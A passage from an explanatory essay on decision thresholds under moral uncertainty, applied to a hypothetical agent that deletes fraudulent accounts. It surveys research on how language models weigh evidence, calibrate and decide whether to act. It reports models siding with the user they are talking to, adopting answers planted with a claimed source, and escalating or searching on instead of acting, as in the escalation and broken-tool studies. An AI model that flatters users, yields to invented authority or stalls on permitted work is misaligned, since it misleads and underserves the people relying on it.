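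Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the difficulty is general. A rule that judges each act only by its own risk, and permits some risks but not others, can't always give the same verdict on a series of acts and on the same series described as one act. Such a rule also fails to guide choice when every option exceeds the limit, because it forbids them all equally, even if one is clearly less wrong than the others. Absolutists can avoid these problems by comparing the available options, for instance by choosing the act that does best at avoiding wrongs and considering benefits only to break ties. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that under this rule the slightest difference in the risk of wrongdoing outweighs any benefit. Another solution caps the total moral value of benefits below the weight of a wrong, so that large benefits can justify a small risk of doing wrong but never a certain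 wrong.

### Does each person have a separate claim?

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defended the threshold by asking whom the prohibition protects. If the prohibition exists because each individual may object to how the sniper treats him, she has to justify each shot to the skier she is aiming at. Each skier is 96% likely to be guilty, which is above her threshold, and nobody else can object to the two shots taken together, so she may shoot both. This reply suits account deletion well, because an honest owner's complaint is about losing her own account, and the deletion of a stranger's account doesn't make that complaint stronger.

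Huemer thinks the reply fails in other cases. In his example, the highest acceptable risk of violating any one person's rights is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in three ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building whose 500 occupants have a 10% chance of all being innocent. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Only the first option exceeds the limit, since even in the third each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. The rule therefore forbids shooting the man, which is the least harmful option, but permits destroying a city.

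A defender can answer the part about the cities by applying the limit after the computer has chosen. The soldier then knows that the people he is about to kill are innocent. The account agent does something similar, since it estimates how likely fraud is on the particular account it is about to delete. But applying the limit later doesn't help with the building, where the rule still allows a 10% chance of killing 500 innocent people and forbids a 10.1% chance of killing one. A limit on the risk to each person can protect individuals from unfair treatment, but the agent also needs to consider how many people it might harm.

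### Can an absolutist justify the number?

Another complaint is that thresholds seem arbitrary. Why should a 27% risk of breaking a promise be acceptable and a 28% risk forbidden? In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The tails ticket is more likely to pay at least $2, and the two are equally likely to pay at least $1.

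In his main example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If he made no promise, he would prefer the game. For an absolutist about promises, keeping one is better than any enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. The table gives the chance of reaching each level of value if he is 50% likely to have promised.

| Result at least as good as | Painting | Game |
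|---|---|---|
| Painting when he made no promise | 100% | 50% |
| Seeing the game when he made no promise | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is never less likely to reach any given level and is sometimes more likely, so he should paint. If the promise is only 49% likely, the game has a 51% chance of reaching the middle level and painting has a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore exactly 50%. It falls to 40% if his team also has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game less enjoyable than painting.

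This shows that a threshold needn't be arbitrary, but it doesn't justify setting it at 95%. Stochastic dominance alone would let a judge punish someone who is 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney accepts that this seems too lenient for serious wrongs. He presents the principle as a minimum and says an absolutist may add stricter requirements, but a stricter threshold would need its own justification.

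Tarsney responds to the case of the skiers by saying that an absolutist should judge each choice separately and need not also judge the pair. This holds even if the sniper could hit both skiers with one bullet, because she would still be deciding about each of them. But if she can only hit both or neither, she has a single choice with a 92% chance of being right, and she may not fire. Whether she may kill both with one bullet therefore depends on whether she could also have shot each alone. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive but thinks an absolutist has to accept something like it. If an agent may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, she may presumably do so a thousand times, although she is then almost certain to kill someone innocent. It is hard to explain why she may not press one button that has the same effect as all thousand choices.

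A software agent could easily run into this problem. Suppose it is 96.4% sure that each of 28 accounts is fraudulent, and it must be 95% sure that an action will harm no honest owner. It may delete the accounts with 28 separate commands but not with a single command, because the chance that all 28 are fraudulent is only 36%, even though the result for the customers is the same. An operator should therefore apply the threshold to each account rather than each command.

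Huemer would give up absolutism and give every wrong a large but finite weight. A 4% chance of being wrong then counts against an act 4% as much as certainty would, and two such acts have twice that weight against them. This is the reasoning behind the threshold C/(B + C), and it gives the same verdict on two acts whether the agent considers them separately or together. But that threshold varies with the stakes, so this reasoning doesn't defend a fixed one.

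### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Some rules set a threshold for doubts instead of actions, so the agent ignores any possibility whose probability is below a cut-off. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that what these rules permit depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. In his example, two commanders with a duty not to kill civilians each want to test a missile, and both ignore possibilities below 0.3%. Boris's missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray and hitting a building with 100 civilians inside, which is above the cut-off, so he may not test it. Doris's missile is equally likely to go astray, but it would hit one of two buildings, which hold 99 and 101 civilians, with a 0.2% chance for each. Both chances are below the cut-off, so she ignores them and fires.

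The same trick could hide a risk of any size. Lowering the cut-off when there are more possibilities doesn't solve the problem. A third commander, Morris, has a missile whose risk of going astray is just under 0.3%, so the rule allows him to test it. Suppose a successful test also wins him one of a thousand equally likely prizes. Each successful outcome then falls below the cut-off, so the rule ignores all of them. A cut-off low enough to include them would also include the accident, so the rule would forbid the test, even though the prizes make it more attractive.

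An account agent could make Doris's mistake with innocent explanations. Suppose it is 92% confident of fraud, and the other 8% consists of four explanations at 2% each: a parent's payment card, a holiday abroad, a shared computer and a clerical error. If it ignores every explanation below 3%, it has no doubt left and deletes the account, which loses 0.6 units on average. This is separate evaluation applied to the reasons against acting. A rule that requires a total credence of 95% in fraud avoids the mistake, because 92% is too low however the agent divides the other 8%.

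Barrington suggests a similar remedy. The agent should calculate the total chance that an act violates a duty, exclude acts for which that chance is too high, and choose among the rest by expected value. The last step is needed because a cut-off doesn't rank the acceptable options. In another of his examples, a doctor who ignores risks below one in 500,000 has no reason to prefer a vaccine that kills one patient in 100 million to one that kills one in a million. For the account agent, a credence above 95% should likewise permit deletion without requiring it. At 96.4%, freezing the account is still the better choice if it is available.

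### What acting at 95% guarantees

If a well-calibrated agent deletes only at a credence of 95% or more, an operator can expect at most five wrong deletions per hundred. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) prove a general version of this for agents that act on limited information. If an agent performs an action only when its credence in some claim is at least *p*, the claim is true with probability at least *p* when the agent acts. The proof groups the occasions on which the agent acts by what it knew at the time. The claim is true with probability at least *p* in every group, so its overall probability is also at least *p*.

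The theorem requires that, given what the agent knows when it chooses, whether it acts is independent of whether the claim is true. This condition fails if, for example, an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to delete a shop's account, and the claim is that the shop will be open tomorrow. Before each toss the agent's credence is 50%, but the claim is false whenever it deletes the account. Zamir and Moses show that the condition holds if the agent's information fully determines what it does, or if the claim depends only on what has already happened. Whether an account is fraudulent is usually settled before the agent deletes it, so the theorem applies.

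An agent that makes a hundred independent deletions at exactly 95% will make five mistakes on average, but it has a 38% chance of making more than five and a 99.4% chance of making at least one. An operator who promises that no honest customer will ever lose an account therefore needs a different rule.

A good overall record doesn't show that the agent follows the threshold, either. Zamir and Moses prove that, under the same condition, the probability that the claim is true when the agent acts equals the agent's average credence in it when it acts. An agent that deletes nine accounts at 99% for every one at 60% will be right about 95% of the time, although each deletion at 60% loses 7 units on average. In one of their examples, two agents try to act at the same moment and succeed 99% of the time, even though the first sometimes acts after learning that the second will not. If the first agent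 held back on those occasions, the two would succeed 99.9% of the times it acted. An operator should therefore check the credence behind each deletion as well as the overall error rate.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's credences are the correct ones given its information, so it guarantees nothing for an overconfident agent that reports 96.4% when the right figure is 78%. The guarantee covers only the mistakes an agent makes by acting, so an agent that never deletes a fraudulent account, however strong the evidence, still satisfies it.

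## Do language models add up weak evidence correctly?

The account agent's credences have so far come from Bayes' rule. An agent built around a language model gets its credences from the model, which takes the warning signs as text and outputs a number. The model is not programmed to multiply likelihood ratios. Researchers can grade its number precisely only when they can calculate the correct answer, so most of the experiments use artificial tasks.

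### Chips, coins and complaints

Psychologists have long tested people with bookbags and poker chips. An experimenter secretly picks one of two bags, say one with 75% red chips and one with 25%, the rest being blue, and draws chips from it one at a time. After each draw, the participant estimates the probability that the bag is the mostly red one. With these bags, a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a blue chip 1/3, the same as for the results of the account agent's checks.

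*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for seven open models, ranging in size from 3 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In the simplest task, a model sees 100 coin flips, one per turn, and predicts the next. If every bias of the coin was equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (1 + heads)/(2 + flips), so six heads in eight flips give 70%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 100%. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 for deleting something would wrongly hold back if it made the smaller models' error, and would delete too soon if it made the larger models' error.

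In a second task, the model saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user and had to infer which of four types of user this was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the exactly calculated one, from 0 (identical) to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the type of user but rose from 28 to 53 for the rating. The exact calculation used fuller information about the user types than the models received, so some distance was inevitable. But this disadvantage was the same at every model size, so it can't explain why the larger models' rating predictions were further off.

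The models were also biased toward whoever they were talking to. Samanta and colleagues took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In one version, the model received the facts in neutral installments. In the other, a simulated poster told the story in conversation and the model replied as an adviser. The models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were talking to the poster. This bias shrank in the larger models as damaging facts came out, but tended to persist in the smaller ones.

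An account agent that discusses its suspicions with the account's owner could therefore give too little weight to signs of fraud. If it talks to the person who reported the owner, the same bias could make it more likely to delete the account. In the experiment, verdicts became less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was innocent, so an operator who checked only average accuracy might miss the problem.

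### Why a second agreeing source adds less

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements, from over ten million trials on twelve open models. Kawada and Kellis first measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer to a problem. Then they told the model that a calculator or a user had given a particular answer, and measured again. For example, a model might be asked for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after being told that a calculator gave 137.

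The results roughly fit a simple law:

log of new odds = *w* × log of old odds + push from the new evidence

Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1 and the push is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested most closely on arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. Each new message therefore moved the model's existing odds closer to even, then added its own push. A second message also shrinks the first one's contribution, which is why a second source that agrees with the first adds less.

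Suppose the account agent follows this law with a *w* of 0.5. On the base-3 scale used earlier, it starts at −2 points, and each warning sign adds 1 point, the correct amount for a ratio of 3. But the agent halves its current score before adding each point. At the first sign it halves −2 to −1 and adds 1, which brings it to 0 points, a credence of 50% instead of the correct 25%. The second sign takes it to 1 point, or 75%, and the third to 1.5 points, or 84%. Each sign raises the score half as much as the one before, so the total can never pass 2 points, or 90%.

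| Signs seen | Correct credence | *w* = 0.65 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 42% | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 77% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 5 | 96.4% | 93% | 89% | 80% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | 96% | 90% | 80% |

The agent is too bold at first and too cautious later, so its threshold determines which mistake it makes. If it may freeze accounts at 60% credence, an agent with a *w* of 0.5 freezes them at the second sign, when the correct credence is only 50% and a freeze loses 0.2 units on average. If it may only delete them, which requires 95%, it never acts. An operator who saw it hold back at 90% might think it prudent, but more evidence of the same strength would never change its decision. Even an agent with a *w* at the top of the measured range would need eight signs instead of five to reach 95%.

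Kawada and Kellis tested only pairs of messages, so the example's compounding over five or more signs is an extrapolation. In every model, a second, different message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, as the law predicted, but the reduction was 39% to 71% rather than the predicted 47% to 91%. The example also assumes that each sign shifts the model by the right amount. In the arithmetic trials, a single message pushed the model toward the proposed answer about as hard as a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more should. If a model treated a warning sign like that, the account agent would delete at the first one.

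The source a user claimed for an answer also affected the models. When the user introduced a wrong answer with "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is", the models accepted it more often, by a median of 18 percentage points. Users can invent such a source, and someone who wants a rival's account deleted could do the same.

A model's own checks had little influence on which solutions it adopted. Kawada and Kellis gave the twelve models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke at least one of the rules, and the models adopted 93% to 100% of them. When asked separately to check the same solutions, with room to work, eleven of the twelve correctly rejected at least 90%, yet they still adopted nearly all the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every solution even though it rejected all of them when checking. An account agent with this fault could delete an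 account because a tool labeled it "fraudulent", even though the agent would find that verdict wrong if asked to check it. To prevent this, the operator could run the check as a separate step and let its result block the deletion.

### Counting one source several times

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali tested whether models take into account that some reports share a source. Each of their 2,976 cases has a yes-or-no question and two sources that issue three reports each. A report is right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The cases differ in how correlated a source's reports are. At a correlation of 0 the reports err independently, and at 1 they are copies. The prompt states all of this, which is enough to calculate the exact credence.

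The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and how many they did count as in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small Anthropic model, and it ran with its reasoning switched off.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight | Weight in Haiku 5.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
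| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku overweighted agreeing reports at every level, and did so most when the reports were copies. In the earlier example of six alerts from two origins, the correct credence in fraud was 50%. An agent that counted each group of three copies as 2.9 signs would report a credence of 98.5%, delete the account and lose 9 units on average.

GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model also run without reasoning, made the opposite error. On a logarithmic scale, its answers moved only about 28% as far as the evidence justified. If the account agent responded that weakly to each sign, its credence would be about 34% after five independent signs, and it would need seventeen to reach its threshold.

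Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two larger models that could reason before answering, made neither mistake. At the two middle levels of correlation, their weights were within 0.01 of the correct ones.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were in fact independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which made them discard good evidence. Their answers went from almost exact to typically off by about 21 percentage points. Haiku also got worse when the reports were independent, but it improved when they were copies. Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 independent cases and improved slightly anyway. An operator who tests such an instruction should therefore measure whether it makes the answers more accurate,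 not only whether the model follows it.

The way a program groups evidence into records can change how much that evidence affects a language model's answer, even when the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words of evidence for one answer to a question, either as one record or as four 40-word records. Splitting text from a single source into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

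In a control experiment, both versions had six slots, the same headings and the same total length, and differed only in whether the words filled one slot or four. The effect was in the same direction in all 16 comparisons. Liu and colleagues also compared a single record of 40 words with a single record of 160. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, this fourfold increase in evidence changed the answer less than splitting the 160 words into four pieces did. But in a further test with invented product reviews, the effect reversed for some models.

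This resembles the difference between separate evaluation and pooling, except that the software feeding the model makes the choice. If a tool condenses five independent warning signs into one record, the model may treat them as a single reason and wrongly withhold action. Spreading one customer's complaint over four records could instead cause a premature deletion. Liu and colleagues propose that a program group the records by origin before the model sees them, remove duplicates within each group, and give each group one contribution of limited size. The program has to get the origins from somewhere other than the text, because records from one source can read the same as records from several.

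Grouping reports under source headings may not reduce error much by itself. Shao and colleagues also listed the six reports under the names of their two sources, and the average squared error across the four models fell by less than 0.002. But the six reports stayed separate, and the prompt had already stated which ones shared a source.

### Order and long conversations

The order of the signs shouldn't affect an agent's credence, but under Kawada and Kellis's law it does, because later messages shrink the contribution of earlier ones. Suppose the account agent, again with a *w* of 0.5, sees one sign of fraud and one equally strong sign of honesty. The two should cancel and leave its credence in fraud at 10%, but the agent ends at 25% if the sign of fraud comes first and at 50% if it comes last. Kawada and Kellis found that later messages had more influence in all nine models.

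*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that when models answered questions from groups of conflicting documents, the first documents in a group had disproportionate influence. So an operator can't assume that the last item always matters most. They can test for order effects by showing the model the same signs in several orders and checking whether its credence crosses the threshold in only some of them. The paper also found that several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct arguments for the other side.

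Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models repeatedly play a simple game against an opponent who chose between two moves with fixed probabilities. They trained small decoders to read a model's estimate of those probabilities from its internal activity. The estimates gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and the updates departed further from Bayes' rule as the game went on, partly because the models reacted too little to new rounds late in the game. An agent that has watched an account for weeks might similarly fail to act on the sign that should take it past its threshold.

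The decoded estimates were also more accurate than the models' stated ones in four of five tests. A model can therefore extract information from its evidence that its stated credence leaves out, and an agent that compares only the stated credence with a threshold will lose that information.

A model's confidence may not rise steadily as consistent evidence comes in. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked GPT-4o and other models of its generation to predict a curve from points revealed one at a time, without written reasoning. The models' confidence first fell and then recovered. Unlike the models, a standard statistical method given the same points became steadily more certain and finished in the same state whatever their order. Showing the most informative points first made the dip come earlier, and a contradictory point near the end left the least time for recovery. An agent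 that closes a case when its confidence is low could do so during a temporary dip.

Giving a model the full list of evidence in a fresh prompt may help. When Samanta and colleagues put all the coin flips so far into one prompt instead of a running conversation, the smaller models sometimes gave noticeably different predictions. The difference was smaller in larger models, but calibration errors remained in both formats.

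### Do current models still have these problems?

Most of these measurements come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and several tests didn't let the models reason before answering. A *w* of 0.5 is therefore not a sound basis for predicting what Opus 5.5 will do. The near-perfect scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show that the best current models can combine dependent reports when a prompt gives them all the probabilities.

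But Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are also current, and an operator with millions of accounts to screen will be tempted to use something like them because they are cheap. They differed from the stronger pair both in size and in whether they could reason, so Shao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether switching on reasoning would be enough.

Real warning signs also don't come with likelihood ratios. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both with extensive reasoning, on evidence from published biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results on related drugs, genes and cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

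Given one true and one false hypothesis, each model gave the true one a higher probability about three times in four. But the probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their squared errors were no smaller than those from answering 50% every time. The stated probabilities were generally too low. The models started from inaccurate probabilities and then changed them too much in response to individual results. The order of the results also affected the updates.

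If an account agent has a threshold of 0.95, probabilities that are too low would mostly make it wrongly hold off, while overreacting to one striking sign could still make it delete an account prematurely. Lowering the threshold wouldn't correct both errors. Newer models, then, still seem to have less trouble with the arithmetic than with judging how strong each piece of evidence is, which Shao and colleagues' prompts supplied.

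### Does training on correct answers help?

Training a model to state accurate credences helps on tasks similar to those in the training. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a scoring rule under which a model does best, on average, by stating its true credence. One trained version had a squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, and it ranked the hypotheses better than Opus 5 did. When they trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept its calibration but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Rescaling an existing model's probabilities to fit past cases, without retraining it, brought its calibration close to that of the trained models but couldn't improve its ranking.

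Samanta and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2026) improved a model's recommendations to users by fine-tuning it on the behavior of an assistant that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The evaluation focused on whether the model made the same choices as the assistant. A model with the wrong credences can still make the right choices if those credences fall on the right side of the threshold, so the result doesn't show that the trained model would choose correctly with a different threshold.

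Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied credences directly in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Their two small models read chains of reports in which some reports repeated old observations and others added new ones, with links showing which was which. One version of the training gave the models exact Bayesian answers for individual chains. After that training, eight repetitions of old evidence still changed the models' odds by a factor of about 3 on average, as much as one new warning sign does in the account example.

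A second version of the training also penalized a model for changing its answer after a repetition, or for changing it by the wrong amount after new evidence. This reduced the effect of eight repetitions to a factor of about 1.1. The error in responding to new evidence fell by 41% in one model and 44% in the other, so the models hadn't learned to ignore new evidence along with repetitions. Training on correct answers one case at a time was therefore not enough to stop double counting, and the models also had to learn how answers to related cases should differ.

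Huang and colleagues tested only artificial reports whose origins were correctly marked. An account agent would need its tools to mark origins too. Otherwise, even a model trained to discount repetitions will count a complaint and a ticket that copies it as two pieces of evidence.

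## Do AI agents act when their evidence says they should?

An agent can have the right credence and still make the wrong decision. Suppose the account agent has seen five independent signs of fraud and correctly puts its credence at 96.4%. It has no milder action available and nothing more to learn, but it leaves the account alone because it isn't applying the 95% threshold that its payoffs imply. Another agent might apply that threshold but leave the same account alone because it combined the signs badly and reached only 80%. The operator sees the same result in both cases, but training in how to combine evidence would help only the second agent.

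An operator therefore has to test separately whether the agent's credence is calibrated and whether the agent acts once its credence reaches the threshold set by how harmful each possible mistake would be.

### The thresholds models use when nobody sets one

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both in eight language models. The models made two-way predictions about records of real human decisions: whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers rated a comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human.

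The researchers controlled the model's credence by telling it how reliable the prediction was likely to be. For example, they told it that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure, recorded how often the model escalated, and fitted a straight line to the results. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%, where the model is as likely to act as to escalate.

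The last column of the table applies their formula for the best threshold in reverse. It shows how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation for the model's threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
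| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right. The prompts didn't specify how bad an error is compared with an escalation, so the other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves. But if an error is four times as bad, the right threshold is 75%, and two of the eight models act too readily while six escalate too readily. Counting an escalation as a loss of 1, GPT-5-mini acts about half the time at 53% accuracy, although the expected loss from acting is 1.88. GPT-5-nano escalates about half the time at 91% accuracy, although the expected loss from acting is only 0.36.

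An operator who switched from one of these models to the other would change how often the agent acts, perhaps without meaning to. Model size doesn't predict caution, because the larger model was more cautious in the Qwen family and less cautious in the GPT-5 family. The single number for each model is also only a rough summary, since several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

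The researchers then left out the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often without a figure as it did when told it was 85% accurate, they took its estimate to be 85%. This assumes that the model uses the same threshold in both situations. The estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate but was still one of the two models least likely to act on it.

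GPT-5-mini's estimates of itself were as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 points too high on some toxic comments. Its average estimate was still 80%, close to the actual 78%, so an operator who checked only the average would have called it well calibrated.

Calibration is harder to assess over a long task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated about the task as a whole. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the agent is correctly 98% sure of getting each step right. It will complete the whole task without error 67% of the time if its errors are independent, but 98% of the time if they all come from a single misunderstanding that would ruin every step.

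Lin and colleagues also examined records of four models working for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. An agent that leaves its irreversible action until the end could therefore be relying on its least reliable credences.

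### Telling models what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to get two models to use the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, let them reason more, or did both. The table shows how often each model then chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Change to the model's task | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
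| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved little with either extra reasoning or stated costs alone. Extra reasoning made its predictions better but also led it to escalate less, so it acted too often. Stating the costs gave it a reason to escalate, but it seems to have needed the extra reasoning to apply them.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost every decision correctly when errors cost from 2 to 50 times as much as an escalation, even on the film predictions, which the researchers had left out of training.

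Without the accuracy figure, the trained model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic on it. With an error penalty of 4, it then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to act on its credence, but the credence was still unreliable. An account agent trained this way might apply the right rule to a credence of 96.4% that it had made up.

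### Searching on after the source has failed

Those tests measured accuracy after giving the models all their evidence at once. An agent that uses tools has to build up its view over many steps, and it can fail by never making a decision.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a search tool that sometimes broke. The agents had up to eight actions to answer a question that required two facts. In some runs the tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs, and in others it recovered after one to three failures. One useless result was therefore a weak reason to give up on the tool, but many in a row were a strong one.

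To learn what an agent thought of each result without disturbing it, the researchers asked a separate copy of the conversation. The agents whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point, but when the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 of the 284 right.

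The agents might have expected further searching to help, so the researchers asked the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering now at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B's estimates favored answering now at 2,443 points, and it answered at 267. These estimates may not reflect what drives a model's behavior, but an operator who relied on them would have predicted the models' actions badly.

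In this test, a wrong answer scored the same as no answer, so C and the threshold for answering were both zero. An agent should have answered before its actions ran out, however unsure it was. The original prompt mentioned neither the scoring nor the limit on actions, which might excuse the agents, but giving them more information didn't make them respond to the evidence.

- When the researchers stated the limit and the scoring, the 7B and 8B models gave most of their answers to broken-tool questions on the last permitted action. Doubling the limit moved those answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled the number of searches, with no gain in success.
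- Four open models received an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row. Two of them followed it partly, and the other two often answered early whatever they had judged.
- Three models saw a running count of their own useless judgments at every step. They still didn't stop on the count.
- Qwen3-32B, allowed to reason at length, answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool was broken for good. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before it had seen a single real result.

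The researchers then took the decision away from the agents. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, counted useless judgments and forced the agent to answer after five in a row. Like the cumulative-sum chart in a factory, the count restarted from zero after a good result, since a tool that has recovered is worth using. The rule raised average success for all four open models and for Haiku 4.5, which went from 50% to 60%. Doubling the number of permitted actions no longer changed when the agents answered.

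Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. It still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. When a tool was permanently broken, the rule raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 40% to 51%. Across all conditions, the rule raised it by an average of about two percentage points, too small a gain to be conclusive with 100 questions.

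Part of the improvement came from forcing the agent to answer. A control version that declared results useless equally often, but at random steps, came within 1 to 3 percentage points of the real rule. For Qwen2.5-7B, stating the limit and the scoring raised success more than the rule did. The rule's setting of five also suits tools that recover within three failures, and the rule can make the agent give up just too soon on a tool that takes longer.

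An account agent makes the same mistake if it keeps querying a security company's dead feed while a fraudster uses the account. The remedy doesn't transfer directly, because a wrong deletion loses 19 and a wrong answer in this test lost nothing. After five useless checks, the harness should make the agent stop checking and compare its credence with its thresholds, without forcing it to delete the account.

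### Gates that depend on the action

A harness can also decide which actions need more evidence. Suppose an agent remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether the agent should confirm the address before shipping depends on what is in the parcel. They find up to three ranges of stakes, each with a different best choice.

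To see how the ranges arise, suppose the remembered address has a 28% chance of being wrong. Declining to ship loses 1 unit, and a check that is right 90% of the time loses 0.1.

| Loss from shipping to a wrong address | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | Ship |
| 1.7 to 20.6 | Check first |
| Above 20.6 | Decline without checking |

At the highest stakes, the check isn't worth running, because even a reassuring result would leave a 4% chance that the address is wrong, and shipping would be barely worthwhile at best. A more reliable check would extend the middle range. The doctor's testing thresholds work the same way, except that here the stakes vary and the credence stays the same.

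Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a gate that examines each action before the agent carries it out. It measures losses on a scale where a refusal counts as a loss of 1. The gate allows an action only if the expected loss is at most 0.5 and the probability of losing more than 0.5 is at most 5%. For any action that would lose more than 0.5 if it failed, the second limit requires a credence of at least 95% that the action will succeed. Once the possible loss exceeds 10, the limit on expected loss is stricter. For example, a possible loss of 19 requires a credence of 97.4%. If an action exceeds either limit, the gate looks for a check that could change the decision, and it refuses the action if no check is worthwhile.

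The researchers tested the gate on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. They secretly changed some of the agent's stored facts. They also tried the gate's central decision rule on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps.

| Test and policy | Cases with a harmful action | Safe actions carried out | Cases with any approved action |
|---|---|---|---|
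| ToolSandbox, always act | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 100% | 62.7% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% | 44.2% |
| AppWorld, always act | 18.9% | 100% | 100% |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 54.7% | 37.4% |
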